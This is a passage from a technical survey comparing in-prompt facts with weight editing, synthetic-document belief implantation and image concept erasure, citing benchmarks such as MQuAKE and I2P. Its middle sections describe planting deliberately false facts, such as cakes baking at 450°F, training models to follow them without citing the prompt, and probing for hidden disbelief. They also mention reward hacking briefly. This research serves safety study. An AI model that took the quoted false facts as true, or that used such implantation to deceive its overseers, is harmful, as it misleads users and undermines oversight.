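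Two-step questions also make up much of MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with questions of up to four steps. One question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

Models with edited weights did very badly on the multi-step questions. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of these questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% correctly with the old facts. ROME scored 7.4% and constrained fine-tuning 1.5%, although the fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it had taught the model only 46.9% of the new facts.

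One reason may be that ROME ties a new fact to the subject's name, which a multi-step question often doesn't contain. For example, an edit to Stanton's employer may have little effect when the question mentions only "*WALL-E*'s creator". Having the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, possibly because the model then produces the name itself.

In *K-Edit*, Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to repair weight edits by also editing the facts that follow from them. After a change of British prime minister, for example, they also edited who is married to the prime minister. On GPT-J, this raised accuracy from 8.1% with MEMIT to 14.5%. The gain was about half as large when they left out the facts that the test asked about. They excluded retrieval methods because these change how the model is used, and they did not test stating the new fact in the prompt.

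RippleCOT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds worked reasoning to the prompt through five examples, each with a new fact, a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. In one, the new fact is that Richard Dawkins wrote the novel *Misery*, and the question is about the author's nationality. The reasoning goes from *Misery* to Dawkins and from Dawkins to the United Kingdom, and the answer is "British".

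The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE's false facts, in percent. Zhao and colleagues label the prompt that states only the new fact "IKE", but it contains none of IKE's examples.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | New fact only | With "Think step by step" | RippleCOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 18.1 | 12.3 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 87.3 |

Stating only the new fact in the prompt beat both weight edits on both models, by a very wide margin on GPT-J. These small models did better when the prompt included examples of reasoning, but not when it just asked them to reason step by step. The examples mattered less on stronger models. GPT-4o scored 79.1% when asked to think step by step and 87.9% with RippleCOT, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%.

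By default, RippleCOT's examples come from MQuAKE, which helps it on this test. When GPT-J wrote the examples without seeing any from MQuAKE, accuracy was 69.5%, barely higher than with the new fact alone in the prompt. Examples that GPT-4 wrote under the same conditions gave 80.8%, so the method can work without examples from the benchmark, but it then depends on a much stronger model to write them. On RippleEdits, RippleCOT raised GPT-J's score from 26.1% to 47.5%, still slightly below ROME and MEMIT.

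MQuAKE is also a lenient test, because a model needs to answer only one of three phrasings of a question correctly and can reach that answer through wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be right.

Newer research often uses the same old models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) used GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) used GPT-J. These are a poor guide to current models, which reason much better. ROME did much better on Qwen3.5-9B in Ye and colleagues' test of combined facts, which suggests that GPT-J itself was partly responsible for the near-total failure of weight edits on it, though the two tests use different scales. In-context editing has also kept developing, for example in *Towards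 Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Fitting or finding every fact

A developer who corrects one fact can keep the correction in the system prompt. With many facts, the prompt becomes long, slow to process and less effective. *EVEDIT* (2024) tested edits described as events. Stating the facts in the prompt worked best for small numbers of edits, but did worse than a fine-tuning method with 59.

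The usual remedy is to store the facts separately and retrieve only the relevant ones, but these are hard to find when a question takes several steps to answer. The question about *WALL-E* mentions neither Watt nor the University of Glasgow, so a search for facts that resemble the question may well miss the university's move to Beijing.

MeLLo, a method by Zhong and colleagues, therefore retrieves facts one step at a time:

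1. The model writes the next sub-question and a tentative answer.
2. A search finds the stored fact closest to the sub-question.
3. The model checks whether this fact contradicts its answer, and corrects the answer if so.
4. It continues until it can answer the full question.

MeLLo with GPT-J scored 38.9% when its store held only the edits for one question, but 14.2% when it held those for 3,000 questions. With GPT-3.5, the score fell from 52.1% to 30.9% over the same range. MeLLo did much better on real changes, such as new heads of state, where GPT-3.5 still scored 85.5% with all 1,868 edits in the store. MEMIT, which edits the weights, did worse than MeLLo at every number of edits tested, so the need to retrieve facts is not in itself a reason to prefer editing the weights.

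RippleCOT also retrieves facts when there are many, and Zhao and colleagues report almost no loss, with scores of 80.1% for one question's edits and 79.9% for the edits from 3,000 questions. This result is doubtful because *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in the original set of 3,000 questions, edits meant for other questions make 998 of the expected answers wrong. A system that found and applied every relevant edit could therefore score only about 67%. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, but RippleCOT probably used the old one, since its figures for ROME and MEMIT differ from the corrected figures. Zhao and colleagues also give two very different scores for MeLLo on GPT-J with one question's edits, 41.2% and 20.3%.

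### When the prompt is gone

Like a guardrail, a fact stated in the prompt works only while it remains in place. This method is enough for a company that runs its own chat service, but not for a developer who releases the weights or supplies one model to many applications.

Context distillation trains the prompt's effect into the weights by teaching the model to produce the same outputs without the prompt as with it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) did this with CounterFact edits. The trained model matched the prompted one on rephrased questions and was slightly worse on neighboring facts. *In-Context Editing* develops the same idea to avoid the overfitting that comes from training on a single correct answer. Both methods lose prompting's main advantage, that it needs no training, but they use the prompt to produce a better training target.

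A prompt that states a new fact leaves the old one in the model's weights, where it can interfere with the new one. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) warns that methods for making a model more factual can make it worse at following such prompts, because what the model already knows conflicts with the new fact as it reasons.

For an ordinary update, keeping the old fact can be useful. A model that learns of a new president should still know who held the office in 2017. Zheng and colleagues counted how often an edit cut the old answer's probability by more than half. ROME did so for 99.3% of facts, the bare prompt for 64.1% and IKE for 50.5%.

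A prompt can't remove private or dangerous information from weights that will be released. ROME's 99.3% score doesn't prove that editing removes it either, because the score is based on one prompt per fact, and the edited models that Gu and colleagues tested still sometimes chose the old answer.

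## Training on synthetic documents to implant a false fact

An edited model may give the new answer to a direct question but ignore it in a related task, or go back to the old fact as soon as someone objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. The paper compares a system prompt and AlphaEdit with synthetic document fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of generated texts that treat the new fact as true.

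The implanted facts are mostly false on purpose. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes several uses for false beliefs. For example, safety researchers can use them to study how a model acts in a situation they cannot stage, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, which would be a kind of unlearning.

### Generating the documents

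One of the false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues implanted it in five steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them. Each was about 500 tokens long.
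3. The language model criticized and revised each document.
4. The researchers put the same short marker in front of every document and mixed 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture using LoRA. As in pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token of each text, except for the marker, which they left out of the loss.

The long description specifies details that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

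The marker and the web texts help keep the model from bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong. Without them, a model trained on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention that drug when someone asks how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. The model can learn to raise the topic only when the marker is present. This greatly reduced the problem, but the trained models still mentioned their topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

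The documents didn't have to look real. It mattered much more that they stated the fact clearly and agreed with the description. Attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference. Even when the documents opened with a line saying they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the least plausible beliefs became weaker.

### Facts from plausible to absurd

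Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, usually one at a time, and sorted them into four grades by how strongly they conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

| Grade | Number | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
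| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

The last grade is a weak test. The researchers chose surprising real events for it, so even the unedited model often rated a version in which the event never happened as more likely. Their published list for this grade also includes some events that did happen, such as the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

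For the prompting baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between descriptions of the true and false worlds. For AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that existing facts don't use, they split each description into single-sentence claims and made each one a separate edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

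### Baking at 450°F in related tasks

The tests of generality, the first part of belief depth, check whether a model uses the fact without a direct question about it:

- **Downstream tasks** give the model a job in which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications** are questions about consequences, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- **Fermi estimates** are rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

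Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the true world or the false one. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers, so the scores are shares of the clear answers.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both did well on these tests, though egregious false facts carried over less reliably to downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Prompting's success is consistent with the results on RippleEdits, where it also beat weight editing on the consequences of a new fact.

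One subtle falsehood was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted model and the document-trained model both said yes and cited the invented research. The model edited with AlphaEdit discussed both sides and never mentioned the research. According to Slocum and colleagues, AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole.

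### Challenging the belief

The second part of belief depth is robustness, which the researchers tested by challenging the models in three ways. They told a model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns.

The prompt did much worse here. When told to distrust its training, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The document-trained model still output that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result, so its edit had failed too.

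| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Mostly used the fact | Mostly did not | Mostly used the fact |
| Told to distrust its training | Large drop | Poor | Small drop |
| Finding errors in a text | Often rejected the fact | Poor | Missed the error, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave up the fact | Poor | Kept most facts, but fewer egregious ones |

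Document training was least reliable for egregiously false facts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When asked whether the true or false description of such a fact was more likely, neither prompted nor document-trained models chose the false one very often.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts, including the one about cakes, in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe.

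Evidence lowered the document-trained models' belief in the false facts more than argument did. Their belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the full description of the true world. A search result supporting the false fact also swayed the original model, so this drop doesn't prove that the implanted belief was shallow. The drop is still a practical problem for anyone who gives such a model web access.

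The robustness tests are somewhat unfair to prompting. An instruction telling the model to distrust what it has learned competes directly with the system prompt that supplied the fact, whereas training on synthetic documents puts the fact in the weights. For a true correction, such as a new head of state, the developer may want a model that revises its answer when given better evidence.

### Truth probes

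To test internal representation, the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary facts to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for egregious facts. This is weak evidence of deep belief, because prompting passed this test but failed when the model was challenged.

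A stricter test used 20 false and 20 true facts, all implanted in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, along with 20 facts the model already knew. The researchers trained a probe on all but one of these topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only document-trained facts from the two most plausible grades: all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

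Being able to detect an implanted fact does not mean the model disbelieves it. The generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seemed to rely partly on this difference. For the same reason, asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact.

The tests also have to distinguish belief from role-play. A model told to pretend a false fact was true did well on ordinary questions but badly when asked to scrutinize its reasoning. It also dropped the fact more often than the document-trained model when a false answer would have caused harm, at least for subtle facts and those dated before the cutoff. These results suggest that document training does more than teach a model to role-play. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check for an implanted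 belief in much the same way as for any other belief in a model. Document training therefore doesn't solve the problem of telling what a model believes.

Passing all these tests may not predict how the belief affects later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. This can lead to misbehavior in other areas. Documents that created a new association between reward hacking and a style of ethical reasoning influenced what the model learned in later training. Documents meant to break an existing association worked poorly, even though the model appeared to believe them.

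### Varied documents against paraphrases

A simpler way to fine-tune is to rewrite the description of the false world many times and train on the paraphrases. Slocum and colleagues compared this with training on documents from increasing numbers of different writing prompts, using 40,000 texts in every version.

Paraphrases of one text worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, such as the right temperature for a cake. Varied documents worked much better on the tests of generality. A model can learn to repeat 450°F from one text reworded many times, but it seems to need examples from many settings before it uses the number when planning a bakery's budget. Documents also worked better than plain explanatory texts with the same total number of tokens.

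The format mattered less. Generated conversations worked as well as documents if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

### A fair test of AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit changes one fact per edit, but Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant stories with many connected claims. An edit such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't specify which amendment. Adding the state, year and topic makes it clear, but AlphaEdit takes its representation of the subject from one token's activation, which then also contains information about all the earlier words. The researchers report that keeping the edits both clear and short was their biggest difficulty.

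The cake temperature alone would have fitted AlphaEdit's format well, and most of AlphaEdit's simple edits persisted in the tests by Ikram and colleagues. Its failure here is good evidence that it cannot easily implant a detailed story, but weaker evidence that it cannot correct a single fact.

AlphaEdit may also have done worse than it should have because of how it was set up. Slocum and colleagues write that it changed the MLP's up-projection, the first of its two matrices, in a single layer. ROME and MEMIT, which AlphaEdit builds on, change the second matrix, and MEMIT does so in several layers. This difference could just be a mistake in the description.

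The methods also used very different amounts of computation. The documents for one fact totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate, not counting the cost of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on them and an equal number of web texts. The prompt required no training, and AlphaEdit needed only a set of single-sentence edits.

More computation alone would probably not have fixed AlphaEdit's poor results, since giving it many rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement. Document training would also have done poorly with little computation, because belief typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the egregious facts needed more. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve with the amount of computation it typically uses, but not which is best for a given amount.

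Slocum and colleagues did some tuning of all three methods, but they developed their document pipeline on the same Llama 3 70B model family they used for most of the tests. On some other models, document training scored up to about 20% lower on the harder question formats. Within each model family, however, it implanted facts at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

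Document training requires new documents and a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace this process with a single training run, after which a developer would only have to put a fact in the prompt.

The researchers generated documents about thousands of false facts. They put the relevant fact before each document, inside a special tag in the system prompt, and fine-tuned the model to write the document. Because the documents treated the tagged fact as established, the model could learn to do the same with any fact in the tag. The researchers also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They added ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant one or no tag.

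Their main model was Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,025 facts with roughly 500 documents each. They compared it with 25 other copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different fact. The main model was not trained on these 25 facts and received them only in its prompt. An answer counted as belief if it followed the false fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source.

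The single model nearly matched the separately trained ones on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for facts dated after the knowledge cutoff. It did worse on downstream tasks, where it cited the prompt far more often, and on questions that assumed the true version of the fact. It also abandoned the false fact more often when a user pushed back, though far less often than the original model did. In a separate test of 80 facts, it still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model given the same prompt.

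Training on more facts raised the belief rate on simple questions about new facts, from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. Belief in claims from two public datasets also rose with the number of training facts, but from a lower level.

The measure may understate how well an ordinary prompt works in practice. When the original model followed a false fact from its prompt, it almost always said where the fact had come from, and the measure counted those answers as failures. This is reasonable for an experiment that needs the model to be deceived, but a developer who just wants a chatbot to give an updated answer may not mind if it cites its instructions.

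The main problem with the larger Qwen3.6-27B was also that it cited the prompt. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly just following the tag.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for following the fact without citing the prompt. On some tests, this worked as well as separate training, and the model now kept the fact after two rebuttals in 55% of conversations. But the reward closely matched the measure of success, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

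Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating the model's activations into the words they pointed toward and counting words such as "false" and "wrong". When the tag contained a false fact, the top ten words included an average of 0.53 such words for the original model and 0.01 for the model trained on documents. The lower figure is about the same as for a true fact, which suggests that the trained model was not silently rejecting the false one. But the count also fell, from 1.74 to about 0.3, for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, so the training may have made the model less likely to register falsehoods anywhere in that prompt.

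The single model was better at telling invented things from real ones than the models trained on one fact each. When asked whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of about 1%, compared with 12% for the single model and 34% for the separately trained models. All of them recognized real things about equally well. The usual locality tests might not detect the damage to judgments about invented things, because the invented names have no connection to the implanted fact.

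## Negative prompts against concept erasure in image models

In image models, the counterpart of a one-line instruction is the negative prompt, a second piece of text that accompanies the ordinary prompt and names what the image should not contain. Concept erasure, the specialized alternative, changes the model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content. The two are more alike than prompting and unlearning are in language models, because one of the best-known erasure methods trains a model to reproduce the effect of a negative prompt.

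### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022. It is a diffusion model, which means that it makes a picture by removing noise. During training, the developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new picture:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings.
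2. The process starts from pure random noise, in a compressed form of the image called a latent.
3. The network predicts the noise in the latent, given the embeddings, and the program removes a little of it.
4. The program repeats the third step, often about 50 times, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way to make such models follow their input more closely. In training, they randomly left out the description of the image, so that the same network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each step of generation, the network then makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Write $\epsilon(z)$ for the prediction for latent $z$ without a prompt and $\epsilon(z,p)$ for the prediction with prompt $p$. The guided prediction is

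$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z)],$$

where $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ this is just the prediction for the prompt, and higher values push the image further toward it. Experiments with Stable Diffusion often use 7.5. DALL-E 2 and Imagen also adopted the technique, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

### Putting the unwanted concept into the formula

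A negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the missing prompt, so the program uses $\epsilon(z,n)$ instead of $\epsilon(z)$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,n) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z,n)].$$

The image now moves toward the prompt and away from the unwanted concept. The network still makes two predictions per step, so the negative prompt adds no computation.

Suppose a prediction had only two numbers, measuring how far the step moves the image toward a harbor and toward Van Gogh's style. (A real prediction has thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning.) Without a prompt, both are 0. The prompt "a harbor in the style of Van Gogh" gives (1.0, 0.8), and "Van Gogh" alone gives (0.4, 1.0), since he also painted boats. With a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives (7.5, 6.0). With "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt, the harbor gets $0.4 + 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.9$ and the style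 gets $1.0 + 7.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.5$, so the negative prompt removes the style but also weakens the harbor.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found that negative prompts work by cancelling out part of the ordinary prompt, but take effect only after the unwanted content has begun to appear. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes cases, also from Ban and colleagues' research, in which a negative prompt produced the content it was supposed to prevent.

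### Safe Latent Diffusion as a gated negative prompt

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to limit the side effects by steering only where the image is heading toward the unwanted concept. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) makes three predictions per step, one without a prompt, one for the prompt and one for the concept $n$. It combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z) - \mu\,(\epsilon(z,n) - \epsilon(z))\big].$$

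The gate $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the prediction:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; k\,|\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z,n)|) & \text{if } \epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z,n) < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ sets how easily the gate opens, and $k$ sets how quickly it reaches full strength. (The published formula has a maximum instead of this minimum, but the paper's text describes a cap at 1.) SLD can also start its corrections after the first few steps, so that the picture's composition can form, and it adds momentum, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

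Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from weak to maximum. The medium setting starts after ten steps and has a threshold of 0.01, while the maximum setting starts immediately and has a threshold of 1. The table shows both settings applied to the harbor example, without momentum.

| Method | Harbor | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Negative prompt | 4.9 | −0.5 |
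| SLD, medium | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| SLD, maximum | 4.5 | −1.5 |

At the medium setting, the gate stays shut for the harbor, which keeps its full strength. At the maximum setting, the gate opens for both numbers, and the result is close to the negative prompt's. Schramowski and colleagues noticed this similarity in real images too. With the gate fully open, the two formulas differ only in their first term, which is $\epsilon(z)$ for SLD and $\epsilon(z,n)$ for the negative prompt.

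### Training the guidance into the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They wanted the new model to produce an image $x$ less often the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_w(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P_0$ belongs to the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, $P_0(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P_0(x \mid c)/P_0(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is also, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image. Taking logarithms and gradients therefore turns the aim into a target for the noise prediction, and ESD trains the model to match it:

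$$L_{\text{ESD}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_w(z,c) - \big(\epsilon_0(z) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z,c) - \epsilon_0(z)]\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

The training target is the guidance formula with the guidance term subtracted instead of added. Training needs only the name of the concept, not images. At each step, the model being trained generates a partly denoised image of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two noise predictions for that image, one prompted with the concept's name and one unprompted, and the model being trained learns to output the combination given by the formula. Training takes 1,000 steps with one example each.

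ESD thus trains into the weights roughly the effect that a negative prompt has at each generation. But the results differ when a user asks for the unwanted concept by name. If both the prompt and the negative prompt are "Van Gogh", the bracket in the guidance formula is zero, leaving the plain prediction for Van Gogh, (0.4, 1.0). The model still follows the prompt, but guidance no longer amplifies the style. ESD with $\eta = 1$ changes the prediction itself to (−0.4, −1.0), and guidance then multiplies this by 7.5, so the image moves strongly away from the style.

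The two methods also differ for prompts unrelated to the concept. If the user asks for "a harbor", with a prediction of (1.0, 0), the negative prompt "Van Gogh" gives (4.9, −6.5). This weakens the harbor and pushes the picture away from a style the user didn't request. ESD would ideally leave the output for this prompt unchanged, because it trains only the prediction for the concept's name.

How close ESD comes to this ideal depends on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the image network takes in the prompt. It therefore mainly affects prompts that name the concept, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains all the other layers, which affects images whatever the prompt. They recommend it for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van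 Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from images in the style of other artists.

### Editing cross-attention in one calculation

Some of the same researchers later developed a faster method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE). *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) compares it with ESD. UCE edits the two cross-attention matrices that compute a key and a value from the embedding of each word in the prompt. Each part of the image produces a query, and the match between that query and a word's key determines how much of the word's value goes into that part of the image.

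To erase an artist, UCE makes the artist's name produce the keys and values of a neutral word such as "art". To erase nudity, it uses those of an empty prompt. Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to change, $v_i^*$ the new output for embedding $c_i$, and $P$ the set of embeddings to preserve. For each matrix, UCE minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert^2.$$

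This has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The calculation takes less than a minute, and the formula generalizes the one MEMIT uses to edit facts in language models. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, notes that an additional term in the objective guarantees the inverse exists.

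A small example shows why the set $P$ matters. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and $W_0$ returns them unchanged. The artist's name is (1, 0), and "art", which $P$ contains, is (0, 1). After the edit, both give (0, 1), as intended. But a second artist's name, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4), so that artist's style changes too. Adding the second artist to $P$ would reduce the damage.

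UCE replaces the concept instead of steering away from it. For a service that controls its users' prompts, the closest simple baseline is therefore to replace the artist's name with "art" before the prompt reaches the model.

### Artists' styles, where the negative prompt lost

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase the styles of four modern artists and one comic series from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared it with SLD at its medium setting and with a negative prompt, each using the artist's name as the unwanted concept. Thirteen people viewed five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same person. The "other artist" column gives the ratings for images in one artist's style after a different artist was erased, so higher is better there.

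| Source of the image | Removed artist (lower is better) | Other artist (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.21 | not applicable |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| SLD, medium | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 | not applicable |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 | not applicable |

ESD-x was clearly the best on both measures. SLD and the negative prompt scored close together, with overlapping margins of error on both. All the methods made the removed style much harder to recognize. Even real works scored only 3.85, so the scale's usable range is narrower than it seems.

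The guidance formula may explain why the negative prompt lost both comparisons. Test prompts such as "Art by [artist]" were almost the same text as the negative prompt, so the two would mostly have cancelled out and left a faint version of the style. The negative prompt also stayed in place when the user asked for another artist, which pushed those images away from a style they didn't have.

A service could easily avoid the second problem by adding the negative prompt only when a request contains the artist's name. Deleting or replacing the name would be even simpler and might also solve the first problem. The study tested neither approach, though a similar keyword search worked well on TOFU. A text search would miss descriptions that don't use the name, and ESD has some advantage there. When Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases such as "A famous landmark of Paris", the share of requests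 for the Eiffel Tower that produced it fell from 79% to an average of 38%.

### Nudity and violence, where it nearly matched

Searching prompts for names does little to prevent offensive images. I2P, a benchmark by Schramowski and colleagues, contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion and that were likely to produce such images. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic as text, yet automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the original model's images as inappropriate.

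Schramowski and colleagues used the same list of about twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", to describe the unwanted content for both SLD and the negative prompt. The negative prompt lowered the share of flagged images to 18%. SLD lowered it to 29% at its weak setting, 19% at medium, 13% at strong and 9% at maximum. SLD therefore did better than the negative prompt only at its two strongest settings, although the researchers conclude that negative prompting is worse at reducing such content. They estimate that the classifiers flag harmless images at a rate of roughly 9%, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all the unwanted content.

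ESD was tested on the same benchmark, so its results can be compared with these, although neither paper does so. Gandikota and colleagues trained one ESD-u model, with $\eta = 1$, to erase the same list of terms and scored its images with the same pair of classifiers. The table shows the percentage of flagged images.

| Category | Original model | Negative prompt | SLD, medium | SLD, maximum | ESD-u, same list |
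|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 20 | 9 | 17 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 23 | 14 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 22 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

The negative prompt did better than ESD in three categories, tied in two, and did worse in two, but it was much worse only for shocking images. Their averages over the seven categories are nearly equal, at 18.3% and 19.1%. SLD at its maximum setting beat both in every category. The comparison is rough because the results come from two experiments. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, while Gandikota and colleagues generated one. ESD also has stronger settings. When Gandikota and colleagues erased only "nudity", 16% of images in the sexual category were flagged with $\eta = 1$, 12%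 with $\eta = 3$ (the same as with the negative prompt), and 8% with $\eta = 10$.

ESD looks better on a narrower measure, the number of images with exposed body parts. The original model produced 796 such images from the I2P prompts, and ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ cut this to 134, a larger reduction than SLD's. Gandikota and colleagues did not include the negative prompt in this test. In the UCE paper, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

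Both kinds of method did better than filtering the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training set and trained it for about 150,000 GPU-hours, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts. On I2P's sexual prompts, classifiers flagged 29% of its images, compared with 12% for the older model with a negative prompt.

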